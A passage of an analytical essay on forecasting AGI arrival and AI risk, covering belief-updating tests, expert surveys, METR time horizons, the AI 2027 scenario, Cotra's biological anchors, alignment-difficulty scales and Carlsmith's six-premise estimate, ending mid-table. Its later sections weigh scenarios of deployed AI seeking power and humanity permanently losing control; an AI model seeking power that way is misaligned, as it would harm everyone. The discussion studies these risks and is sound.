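In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) use this principle to work out how much a series of forecasts should move. They measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in probability. For a rational forecaster, the average movement equals the average reduction in uncertainty.

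Their example is a person who watches two coin tosses and states the probability that both will be heads.

| Tosses | Stated probability | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 0.25² = 0.0625 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 0.25² = 0.0625 |
| **Average** | | **0.1875** |

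The person starts with an uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 and ends with none, so the average movement is exactly right. Someone who jumped to 80% after the first head would move too much. Augenblick and Rabin applied the measure to forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than 3,000 people, and found that the forecasters moved about 20% more than their reduction in uncertainty justified.

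This measure can miss a steady drift. Suppose a forecaster raises the probability of an event from 10% to 100% in nine equal steps, and the event happens. The total movement is 9 × 0.1² = 0.09, exactly the initial uncertainty of 0.1 × 0.9, although every change was upward. To detect drift, one has to look at the average direction of change over many unrelated questions. A single climb from 10% to 100% is weak evidence of drift, because a rational forecaster can see one up to 10% of the time.

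For the same reason, one large revision is weak evidence of irrationality. A rational forecaster who starts at 33% can have up to a two-in-three chance (33 ÷ 50) of reaching 50% at some point. Even under Augenblick and Rabin's tighter limit for a single series that starts at 50%, movement must exceed 2.69 before one can reject rationality with 95% confidence. Exceeding 2.69 would take eleven swings between 25% and 75%.

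Most AI surveys report years, which are harder to test than probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values could come from a rational person if we don't know the range of outcomes that person considered possible. Ajeya Cotra raised her time-horizon forecast from 24 hours to over 100, but that change alone can't show that she updated irrationally. Median dates also tend to move later when nothing happens. A forecaster who is sure AGI will arrive between 2027 and 2126, and considers each year equally likely, has a median at the end of 2076. If ten years pass without AGI or any other relevant news, the median moves to the end of 2081.

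One way to judge a shift in a median forecast is to follow the probability of a fixed event. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put the chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047 at 50%. Those surveyed in 2022 put it at 10% by 2029 and 50% by 2060, and a straight line between those points gives about 33% by 2047. The 13-year shift in the median therefore corresponds to a rise from about 33% to 50% in the probability for 2047. A rational forecaster could easily make a change of that size after a year that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

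The published figures aren't enough to test properly for drift. AI Impacts drew a new sample each time, so its results can't be used to track how individuals revised their forecasts. LEAP can follow individuals, but its averages hide changes in opposite directions that cancel out. Between the two Richter surveys, 15% of participants raised their expected level and 11% lowered it, in each case by more than one point. The participants had also all seen the same AI models released, so their shared upward shift is closer to one observation than to 264 independent ones.

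Sarma and colleagues find it significant that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. This agreement deserves less weight than it would if the methods were independent, because their users are reacting to the same AI models. The forecast date for Millennium Prize problems, though, moved later by a few years between 2023 and 2024. If LEAP's panelists keep raising their probabilities on the same questions from wave to wave, that would be better evidence that they react too slowly. So far, the test scores that exceeded their forecasts are stronger evidence of underestimation than the revisions.

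### Statements by leaders and sceptics

Public statements attract more attention than surveys, but they often omit details needed to score them. A complete forecast defines the event and includes a deadline or range of dates, a probability, and the forecaster's reasoning.

| Source | Event | Timing | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | Before 2028 | 65%, provisional |
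| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years | None |
| Dario Amodei, January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | Two to three years | None |
| Gary Marcus | Another person's forecast of progress in mathematics | None of his own | "Pure fantasy" |
| Anthropic's staff, August 2026 | AI able to make a Nobel-level discovery | By 2030 | None (91% expect it) |

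Legg's forecast is the easiest to score. He put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional figure of 65% (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026). At 65%, his Brier score will be 0.12 if minimal AGI arrives in time and 0.42 if it does not. His definition doesn't list tasks or name a judge, so people could still dispute the outcome. The new figure is higher than the even odds he gave earlier for "by 2028", although that deadline can be a year later than "before 2028".

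Hassabis gives a range of two to three years from October, or late 2028 to late 2029, without saying how confident he is in it. Kanchwala reports that earlier in 2026 he had said three to five years, or about 2029 to 2031, but other outlets quote different earlier ranges, so the exact change is uncertain. Hassabis said "I'm updating nearer and nearer." This is consistent with rational forecasting if he is only describing past changes, but if he expects the trend to continue, he should already have moved his date closer. Kanchwala reports no argument for the range, so outsiders can't check what would change it.

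The forecast by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, will come due first. His range of two to three years from January 2025 falls between January 2027 and January 2028.

Sceptics can be just as vague. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, with being one of the few people to predict AI's progress in mathematics in July 2025. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a prominent critic of the AI industry, called that forecast "pure fantasy." Schmidt's forecast proved right, but nobody can measure how wrong Marcus was because he didn't give a probability. His Brier score would be 0.98 if he meant a 1% chance and 0.64 if he meant 20%. Todd chose the example after the outcome was known, so it is weak evidence about Marcus's overall accuracy and no evidence about his views on AGI.

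*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,334 Anthropic employees and 10,980 American adults, in which 91% of the employees and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. These shares of people can differ greatly from the probabilities people would give. For example, 100% of employees might say they expected this even if each of them thought the chance was only 55%. "Nobel-level" is also open to interpretation, since the Nobel committees often take decades to recognise a discovery.

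Sacher and colleagues also found that more than half of the staff thought AI could take over at least 80% of their present work by 2030, compared with only 5% of American workers. The two groups had similar views of what AI can do today, according to PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups therefore seem to disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, and much less about what would follow if it did.

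The staff's experience may explain part of this. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of staff and 26% of the public said AI cut the time needed for tasks suited to it to a quarter or less. The survey can't show whether staff are seeing early what others will see later or generalising from work that suits AI unusually well.

### A probability and the confidence behind it

Legg seems surer that the chance is over 50% than that it is 65%. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser separate the probability of an event from the confidence behind that probability, and explain why it is useful to report both. They divide confidence into three parts: the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how much new information could change the estimate.

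By this standard, surveys of AGI dates deserve low confidence. Different wordings of nearly the same question gave dates decades apart, which suggests the evidence is unreliable. Disagreement between experts accounts for half the variance in LEAP, so the range of reasonable opinion is wide. The AI Impacts median moved by 13 years in just over a year, so new information can change the estimate a lot. Low confidence does not imply that 2047 or 2050 is too early or too late.

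A forecaster can't predict the direction of the next revision but can state its likely size, which matters most for timing a decision. Suppose that a government puts the chance of some dangerous ability at 50% and expects a decisive test within six months. The test will move its estimate to 0% or 100%, so waiting is worthwhile if a six-month delay does little harm. If no informative test is coming, the government gains nothing by waiting and might as well decide now. Augenblick and Rabin show that the movement a forecaster should expect equals the uncertainty that the new information will remove.

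The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses separate scales for the likelihood of a finding and its confidence in that finding. On the likelihood scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" means at least 90%. Confidence ratings run from "very low" to "very high" and depend on the quality of the evidence and the agreement among experts. In its 2021 report, the IPCC gave a "very likely" range of 2 to 5°C for the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide, with high confidence in the lower end and medium confidence in the upper end.

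In the IPCC's terms, one might call AGI by 2050 "about as likely as not" (33% to 66%), with low confidence. The LEAP panel's implied 40% falls in that range. Such wording would be more informative than a bare date, but nobody can score a confidence label, and a forecaster who attaches "low confidence" to everything has an excuse for every mistake. The probability should still count in full when someone checks the forecast.

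The International AI Safety Report, an assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with advisers nominated by governments, describes the range of expert opinion on the most disputed risks instead of giving its own probabilities. In its first edition, in 2025, expert views on whether people could lose control of AI ranged from considering it implausible to considering it likely. Readers can see how far opinions differ but not how many experts hold each view, and nobody will be able to score the range for accuracy later.

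### Selection and incentives

The 15% of researchers who answered the 2023 AI Impacts survey may differ from the 85% who did not. Grace and colleagues checked for this and found that most groups responded at similar rates, but respondents and non-respondents within a group could still hold different opinions. Of those who responded, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. If only 20% of non-respondents would have said the same, the share among everyone invited would be about 23% (0.15 × 38% + 0.85 × 20%).

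Predicting rapid progress helps company leaders raise money and recruit staff. They also see unreleased models, so they may know more than their critics. Organisations that work on AI risk find it easier to attract donations when danger seems near. Open Philanthropy, which has long treated advanced AI as a major risk, helped to fund LEAP. Critics of the industry also have reputations to protect, and they may lose an audience if they admit that AI is improving quickly. Someone who predicts every January that AGI will not arrive that year will be wrong only once, so records of sceptical statements look better than they should.

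Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, so profession alone does not seem to determine what people expect. But the panel expected much slower progress than the leaders of the largest AI companies did. Those leaders may be unusually well informed or unusually biased, and journalists are more likely to quote those who predict striking dates.

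Outcomes so far suggest that AI leaders are modestly too optimistic about timing. Todd estimates that what they predicted would happen within six months usually took six to eighteen months. If their longer forecasts also took one to three times as long as predicted, Hassabis's "two to three years" would mean two to nine years, or late 2028 to late 2035. Nobody has shown that this ratio holds over longer periods, and forecasts of AGI depend on abilities that six-month forecasts rarely cover.

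## Forecasts built from models and trends

Most survey respondents and company leaders give a date for AGI without showing how they reached it. Other forecasters calculate the date from estimates of the quantities they think determine it, such as the price of computing. Readers can then see which assumptions produce the date and check some of them years before AGI arrives.

### Biological anchors

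In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated when a developer could first afford enough computation to train a transformative model. The answer depends on four inputs:

- the computation needed with the methods of 2020
- the rate at which better methods reduce that amount
- the rate at which hardware gets cheaper
- the amount that developers are willing to spend

Nobody had trained such a model, so Cotra used biology to estimate the first input. She assumed that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, which comes to about 10²⁴ operations over the first 30 years of life (about 10⁹ seconds). That was her lowest "anchor". Her highest, about 10⁴¹, was the number of operations that all animals' nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. She gave most weight to estimates in between, based on training an artificial neural network roughly comparable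 to the brain.

An invented example shows how such inputs become a distribution of dates. Suppose a developer could afford 10²⁴ operations in 2020, and cheaper hardware, better methods and larger budgets together multiply that amount by 2.5 each year, or 0.4 powers of ten. If a transformative model needs 10³⁴ operations, closing the gap of ten powers of ten takes 25 years (10 ÷ 0.4). The table repeats the calculation for other values.

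| Operations needed | Growth of 2× a year | Growth of 2.5× a year | Growth of 3.2× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 2040 | 2035 | 2032 |
| 10³⁴ | 2053 | 2045 | 2040 |
| 10³⁸ | 2067 | 2055 | 2048 |

If all nine combinations are equally likely, the median is 2045, and the chance of affording the computation by 2040 is four in nine, or 44%. Cotra's model applies the same principle to continuous ranges and gave a median of around 2050.

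The amount of computation needed is the most uncertain input. Cotra's lowest and highest anchors differ by 17 powers of ten, which corresponds to 42 years of growth at 2.5× a year. Sarma and colleagues note that estimates of the brain's computing power alone vary by orders of magnitude, and that modest changes to them can shift the forecast by decades.

The growth rates matter a lot too. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar kept Cotra's estimates of the computation needed but replaced some of the other inputs with forecasts that superforecasters made in the 2022 tournament.

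| Chance that the computation is affordable by | Cotra's inputs | Some inputs from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 3% |
| 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| 2100 | 78% | 61% |

With the superforecasters' inputs, the model's median date moved to about 2080, and it gives roughly a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. But when the organisers asked the superforecasters directly about transformative AI by 2070, their median answer was 3.8%. The direct question set a demanding test, a year in which world output is more than 15% above its previous peak, which explains part of the gap. The direct answers were also inconsistent with each other, because the same people gave only a 3% chance to growth of that size by 2100, and it cannot be less likely by 2100 than by 2070.

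In 2022, Cotra moved her own median to 2040. She had come to think that AI able to automate most AI research would count as transformative, and that developers could train it on shorter tasks than she had assumed. Progress had also been faster than she expected. According to Sarma and colleagues, later analyses that put newer trends into models of this type give central dates around 2030, about twenty years earlier than her original median, though they still use the human brain as their reference point.

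Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected in 2021 that brains and computers use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs reveals little about the other. His doubt has a precedent in a 1988 prediction by the roboticist Hans Moravec that a supercomputer would match the brain's processing power by 2010. Supercomputers passed Moravec's threshold by about 2000, but human-level AI did not follow. In Cotra's defence, the brain does show that general intelligence can run on a finite and roughly known amount of computation. But the quantity in Cotra's model is the computation a developer needs to find and train such a system, and the brain does not show how much that is.

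### METR's time horizons

A simpler method is to measure what AI can do and extend the trend. METR's time horizons are the most widely used series. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the successful times. Each AI model then tries every task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time, and the model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50% or 80%.

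A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works, and it does not mean the model can do any two-hour job. The tasks are mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, with instructions that need no background and results that a computer can check. METR compares the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer, since someone who already knows a project would usually be faster.

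The longest 50% horizon was about one hour in March 2025, and it had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would have reached 2^(20/7), or about 7 hours, by November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models that month. Growing from 1 hour to 27 takes 4.75 doublings, so each took about 4.2 months on average. METR estimates the current doubling time at 3.6 months.

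However, these figures come from different sets of tasks. By May 2026, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks, so it needed harder ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an earlier change of tasks and shows how much such a change can affect the figures.

| | Earlier set (170 tasks) | Revised set (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
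| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| GPT-5's horizon ÷ GPT-4's | 16 | 59 |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |

Both columns cover the same two AI models, but the measured progress between the models more than tripled. If the newest tasks raised the top score by 55%, as the revision did for GPT-5, the 27 hours would be about 17 hours on the old scale, and the doubling time would be 4.9 months. The new tasks would have to inflate the score 3.7 times for the doubling time to return to seven months. Some acceleration therefore seems real, but the data don't support a figure as precise as 4.2 months.

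The figures for how long people take on the tasks are another weak point. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its revised set and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in these times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a plausible systematic error could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. The analysis could not test whether METR had hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

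Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for 26 AI models. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models moved through the easier range in 2023 and 2024, so some of the rapid growth in their time horizons in that period is probably a result of measuring ability by task length. This can't explain the growth since March 2025, when the longest time horizons were already about an hour.

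The choice of period also affects the trend. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 over the longer run. After the tasks were revised, *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. METR's November estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time also implies tenfold growth a year, so it shows no sign of the slowdown yet.

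### From test tasks to real work

Even if the trend in METR's tasks is accurate, it may be a poor guide to how well AI does ordinary work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers can check answers in these fields automatically, which makes the fields well suited to reinforcement learning. AI progress on other work may not have accelerated as much.

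METR's November update included some tasks that need judgment. In one, AI models designed tests of AI for METR's own research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the tests good enough to use, although the best model had improved from clearly inadequate to borderline within a year.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the company figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Part of this gap must come from differences in how long people take to do the tasks, because employees who know their own projects work faster than METR's freelancers.

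A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so a constant gap would put real work only about 18 months behind the test tasks at METR's current pace. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated horizon did. If that continues, the delay will keep growing, and dates based on METR's trend will be increasingly too early. Four months at one company is a short record, though, and staff may hand over harder work as AI improves.

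### Forecasts of the trend

In April and May 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute gave 1.5 hours as the starting value. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This was already above the public's median and less than half an hour below the other two, with nearly eight months of the year left.

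The experts' answer almost exactly matches the old trend of doubling every seven months, which turns 1.5 hours in late April into 3.4 hours by the end of December. Doubling every 131 days, METR's estimate for the period since 2023, gives 5.8 hours. The panelists may not have extrapolated from the old trend, but their medians did not reflect the faster growth that METR had reported in January.

The 27 hours from November is a 50% horizon, so it does not settle the question. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes and a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. At the same ratio, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of about 5 hours. That is well above all three medians, although the tasks differ from those the panel had in mind.

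Cotra raised her 2026 forecast for the 50% horizon from 24 hours to more than 100. She had a good reason, since the latest model had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Yet with less than a month of the year left, METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original median. Her forecast was about the true horizon on tasks like METR's old ones. Nobody can now measure that horizon well, so the forecast may never be clearly resolved.

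### AI 2027 and its revisions

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpasses people. The project also published the forecasting model behind the scenario, so critics could examine the equations too.

Part of the model extended METR's trend. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the project has called this trend "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". One version of the model assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the second takes 3.6 and the third 3.24. Infinitely many such doublings would take only 40 months in total (4 ÷ 0.1), at which point the horizon is infinite.

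In 2025 the blogger titotal criticised this curve because its starting point hardly affects the forecast. With the same first doubling time, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months whether AI can do one-hour tasks today or only one-second tasks. Measurements of current AI abilities therefore give the forecast little support.

Progress might still speed up somewhat. Cotra points out that people can split a month-long software project into parts much more easily than a one-hour task, so AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might manage projects of almost any length, with some copies planning and others carrying out the parts. She doubts this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months.

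Early progress was slower than forecast. A commenter on tdo's post read the accelerating line as reaching an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, but METR's best figure was still 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026. The project graded its own predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event that the scenario places in October 2027, 30 months after publication, would come after 46 months, in February 2029.

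The forecasts of the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved later and then earlier again.

| When stated | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI: median of 2028 |
| Late 2025 | AGI: median of around 2030 |
| August 2026 | "Superhuman AI Researcher": 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | "Superhuman AI Researcher": likely during 2027 |

Even at publication, his median was a year later than the scenario's date. He regarded 2027 as the most likely single year, which can come before the median when a distribution has a long tail of later dates. The events in the table also differ. A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI so good at research that a company would choose to keep it over a team of the best human researchers. The forecasts have moved in both directions, so they at least don't show the steady drift that would suggest irrational updating.

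The November revision came mainly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

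This forecast relies heavily on one estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If the true figure were 1.3 and AI accounted for the same share of the increase, the speed-up due to AI would be only about 1.2-fold. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't repeat the assessment. Lifland and colleagues support their date with several simple extrapolations, most of which give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Many of these use data or self-reports from the same company over the same months, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

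### Allowing for a wrong model

Less than three months before METR's assessment, the project had published forecasts from its latest model. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the chance of at least a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 was less than 4%. Either something unlikely had happened, METR's estimate was too high, or the model was wrong.

Suppose that someone was 80% confident in the model and thought that, if it was wrong, the chance of such a speed-up was 30%. If the speed-up is real, confidence in the model should fall to 35%:

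(0.8 × 0.04) ÷ (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.30) ≈ 0.35

Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in the model but reached no firm conclusions. They also kept the model and selected only the simulated histories that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, which gives a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. This method is consistent if the model's structure is sound and only its inputs were off, but if the structure is wrong, the precise date comes from a small set of simulations that happened to fit.

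A model's interval reflects uncertainty about the model's inputs but not about its equations. Cotra's interval covers different estimates of the brain's computing power, but a wider range of estimates can't represent the possibility that the brain is the wrong comparison.

Forecasters can allow for the chance that a model is wrong by mixing its distribution with a broader one. Suppose a model gives an 80% interval of 2027 to 2031, and a forecaster has 70% confidence in the model. If the model is wrong, the forecaster puts the chance of a date in that interval at only 20%. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20%, or 62%, so the forecaster's own 80% interval has to be wider. The 70% is a judgment, and the best evidence for it would be the track record of similar models, but there is hardly any such record for AGI.

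In her 2020 forecast, Cotra kept about 10% of her probability for the possibility that transformative AI would need more computation than any of her anchors suggested. She also warned that her model overstated the chance of transformative AI in the near term, because data, testing or regulation could delay it after the computation became affordable. She thought the model understated the chance for dates late in the century, because researchers might well have found a completely different route by then.

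Among the signals that forecasters use, Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power high and specific arrival dates low. They trust computing trends because these follow from the economics of hardware. They also find information in scaling laws, the regular improvement of AI models as developers add computation and data, and in investment, though companies that predict early AGI are often the ones spending the money. The computation used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, which would mean 64 to 216 times as much in three years. Turning that growth into a year for AGI requires further assumptions about what the added computation will achieve, such as Cotra's anchors or the accelerating curve in *AI 2027*.

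## Estimates of how hard alignment is

People who forecast when AGI will arrive can track the price of computing or the length of the tasks that AI completes. Nobody has a comparable measure of how hard alignment is, or of how much of the work researchers have finished. Developers can test a model on work that people can check, but they also need AI to behave well on work that people can't check, and they will have little evidence about that until AI is doing it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model will apply what it learned in training to new situations. He thinks they are unlikely to find one soon without help from more powerful AI.

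Estimates of how hard alignment is are harder to check than forecasts with dates, because when an AI model behaves well, developers may have solved alignment or may not have reached the hard part yet. *How hard a problem is alignment?*, a post from early 2026, names disagreement about difficulty as a major reason why experts' estimates of catastrophe risk vary widely. The extinction estimates in the 2022 tournament also varied widely.

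### Steam engines, Apollo and P versus NP

Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a graph showing how people with different views spread their probability over five levels of difficulty for alignment: trivial, steam engine, Apollo programme, P versus NP, and impossible. P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, was unsolved when Olah drew the graph.

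*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, which expands Olah's scale, explains how such a spread is useful. Researchers raise the chance of a good outcome by dealing with one level of difficulty after another. Suppose someone gives 10% to trivial, 30% to steam engine, 35% to Apollo, 15% to P versus NP and 10% to impossible. By this person's estimate, the chance of success is 40% if the world does only enough work for a steam-engine problem, and 75% if it does enough for an Apollo problem.

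*How hard a problem is alignment?* tries to quantify the labels by using language models to estimate the work that went into each effort.

| Effort | Person-years | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Making steam engines reasonably safe | 15,000–30,000 | About 1700 to 1900 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million | 1903 to 1972 |
| P versus NP | 3,000–6,000 so far | Since 1971 |
| AI safety and alignment | 3,600–27,000 so far | Since 2001 |

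These figures are very rough, and they count different things, since the steam row covers only safety work and the Apollo row covers nearly all of rocketry. They still show a problem with the scale, because P versus NP has taken far less work than Apollo but is higher on Olah's graph. P versus NP is hard because it seems to need a new idea that few people are equipped to find, so a government can't speed it up much by hiring more people. AI has weakened even the comparison with P versus NP by solving another famous mathematical problem, on fluid flow, in September 2026. But a computer could check that proof, and nobody has a similar check for whether a superhuman AI is aligned.

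The time needed depends heavily on which of the two engineering levels alignment requires. If researchers have done 10,000 person-years of alignment work, the post's middle estimate, and the total grows by 25% a year, they would reach 30,000 person-years in about 5 years and 3.5 million in about 26. The post's author guesses that the work is 10% to 20% done, which implies a total of 50,000 to 100,000 person-years and another 7 to 10 years at that pace. He does not expect the field to finish in time.

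The labels also leave out how many failures people can survive along the way. Thomas Savery patented the first commercial steam pump in 1698, and engineers could then learn from boiler explosions over two centuries. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that developers and governments would fail to solve even a problem this hard unless they take the risk of extinction more seriously. Olah's comparisons give people a common vocabulary and raise useful questions about how much work alignment will take, whether it needs a new idea, and how much room there is for error. They don't supply a base rate, because nobody has shown that alignment resembles any of these efforts in the ways that made them easy or hard.

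Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the range of difficulty more simply, by what the company should do.

| Scenario | What is true | Anthropic's role |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing training methods are largely sufficient | Speed up AI's benefits and help with misuse and social disruption |
| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it | Find safe ways to train powerful AI and spread them |
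| Pessimistic | Nobody can control AI that is much more capable than people | Collect evidence of this and sound the alarm |

Anthropic gives no probabilities for the three scenarios, so nobody can score them as a forecast. They are useful for planning, since Anthropic states in advance which actions depend on which scenario is true. But Anthropic also warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until someone builds very powerful AI. If so, years of good behaviour by AI systems would do little to tell them apart.

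### Carlsmith's six premises

A forecaster can break the path to catastrophe into steps instead of judging the difficulty of alignment as a whole. Carlsmith (2021) did this for the period up to 2070 in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written while he worked at Open Philanthropy. He considers AI that makes plans, understands how power works, and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. He assigns each step a probability, assuming the earlier steps happen.

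| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build such AI at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that will but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed AI seeks power and causes more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
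| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Only the third premise is directly about the difficulty of alignment. Raising its probability to 100% and keeping Carlsmith's other numbers gives an overall risk of about 13%, while lowering it to 10% gives 1.3%. The risk also depends on incentives, how carefully companies deploy AI, and whether people can contain the damage.

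In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the premises. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first, third, fourth and fifth premises would be enough to raise the product from about 5% to 10.7%. His tests with low and high inputs gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits. That figure has no 2070 deadline and covers more than the six-step path, so it is not a straightforward update of the 5%.

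Critics object that long chains of premises make estimates too low, an error Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy". People hesitate to give any single step more than, say, 90%, so a chain of six steps can't exceed 53% and a chain of ten can't exceed 35%, however strong the argument. They also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. Expensive accidents are more likely in a world where misaligned AI is tempting to deploy than they seem today, and a forecaster who forgets this will give the fourth premise too low a probability. Catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises is false. For example, a laboratory might build dangerous AI out of curiosity, without any strong incentive.

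Carlsmith accepts all of these points and would add a percentage point or two for routes outside the chain. He replies that a short argument has the opposite fault, because it can hide how many things have to happen. He checked his estimate by reducing the argument to three premises: the AI is feasible (65%), aligning it is much harder than building a tempting misaligned version (35%), and the misaligned version causes an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is again about 5%. This is only weakly reassuring, since by then he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to keep his answers consistent. The 1% to 40% range is a better guide to what the method can establish than the 5% estimate.

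### Averages of uncertain chains

Carlsmith gave one number for each premise, although he was unsure of all of them. Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that using single numbers hides how likely it is that the risk is low. He surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. They answered a modified version of Carlsmith's questions, which assumed that AGI is invented, set no deadline and left out deliberate misuse. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%. When Bates asked directly for the chance of catastrophe, the average was 23.2%.

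Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a respondent's answer at random for each of the six premises, independently of the others, and multiplied the six answers. About half the results were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or higher. His headline figure is the geometric mean of the results, about 1.6%.

The drop from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from the choice of average, not from a discovery about AI. A smaller example has two premises, each with a probability of either 10% or 90%, and all four combinations are equally likely.

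| Premise A | Premise B | Chance that both are true |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
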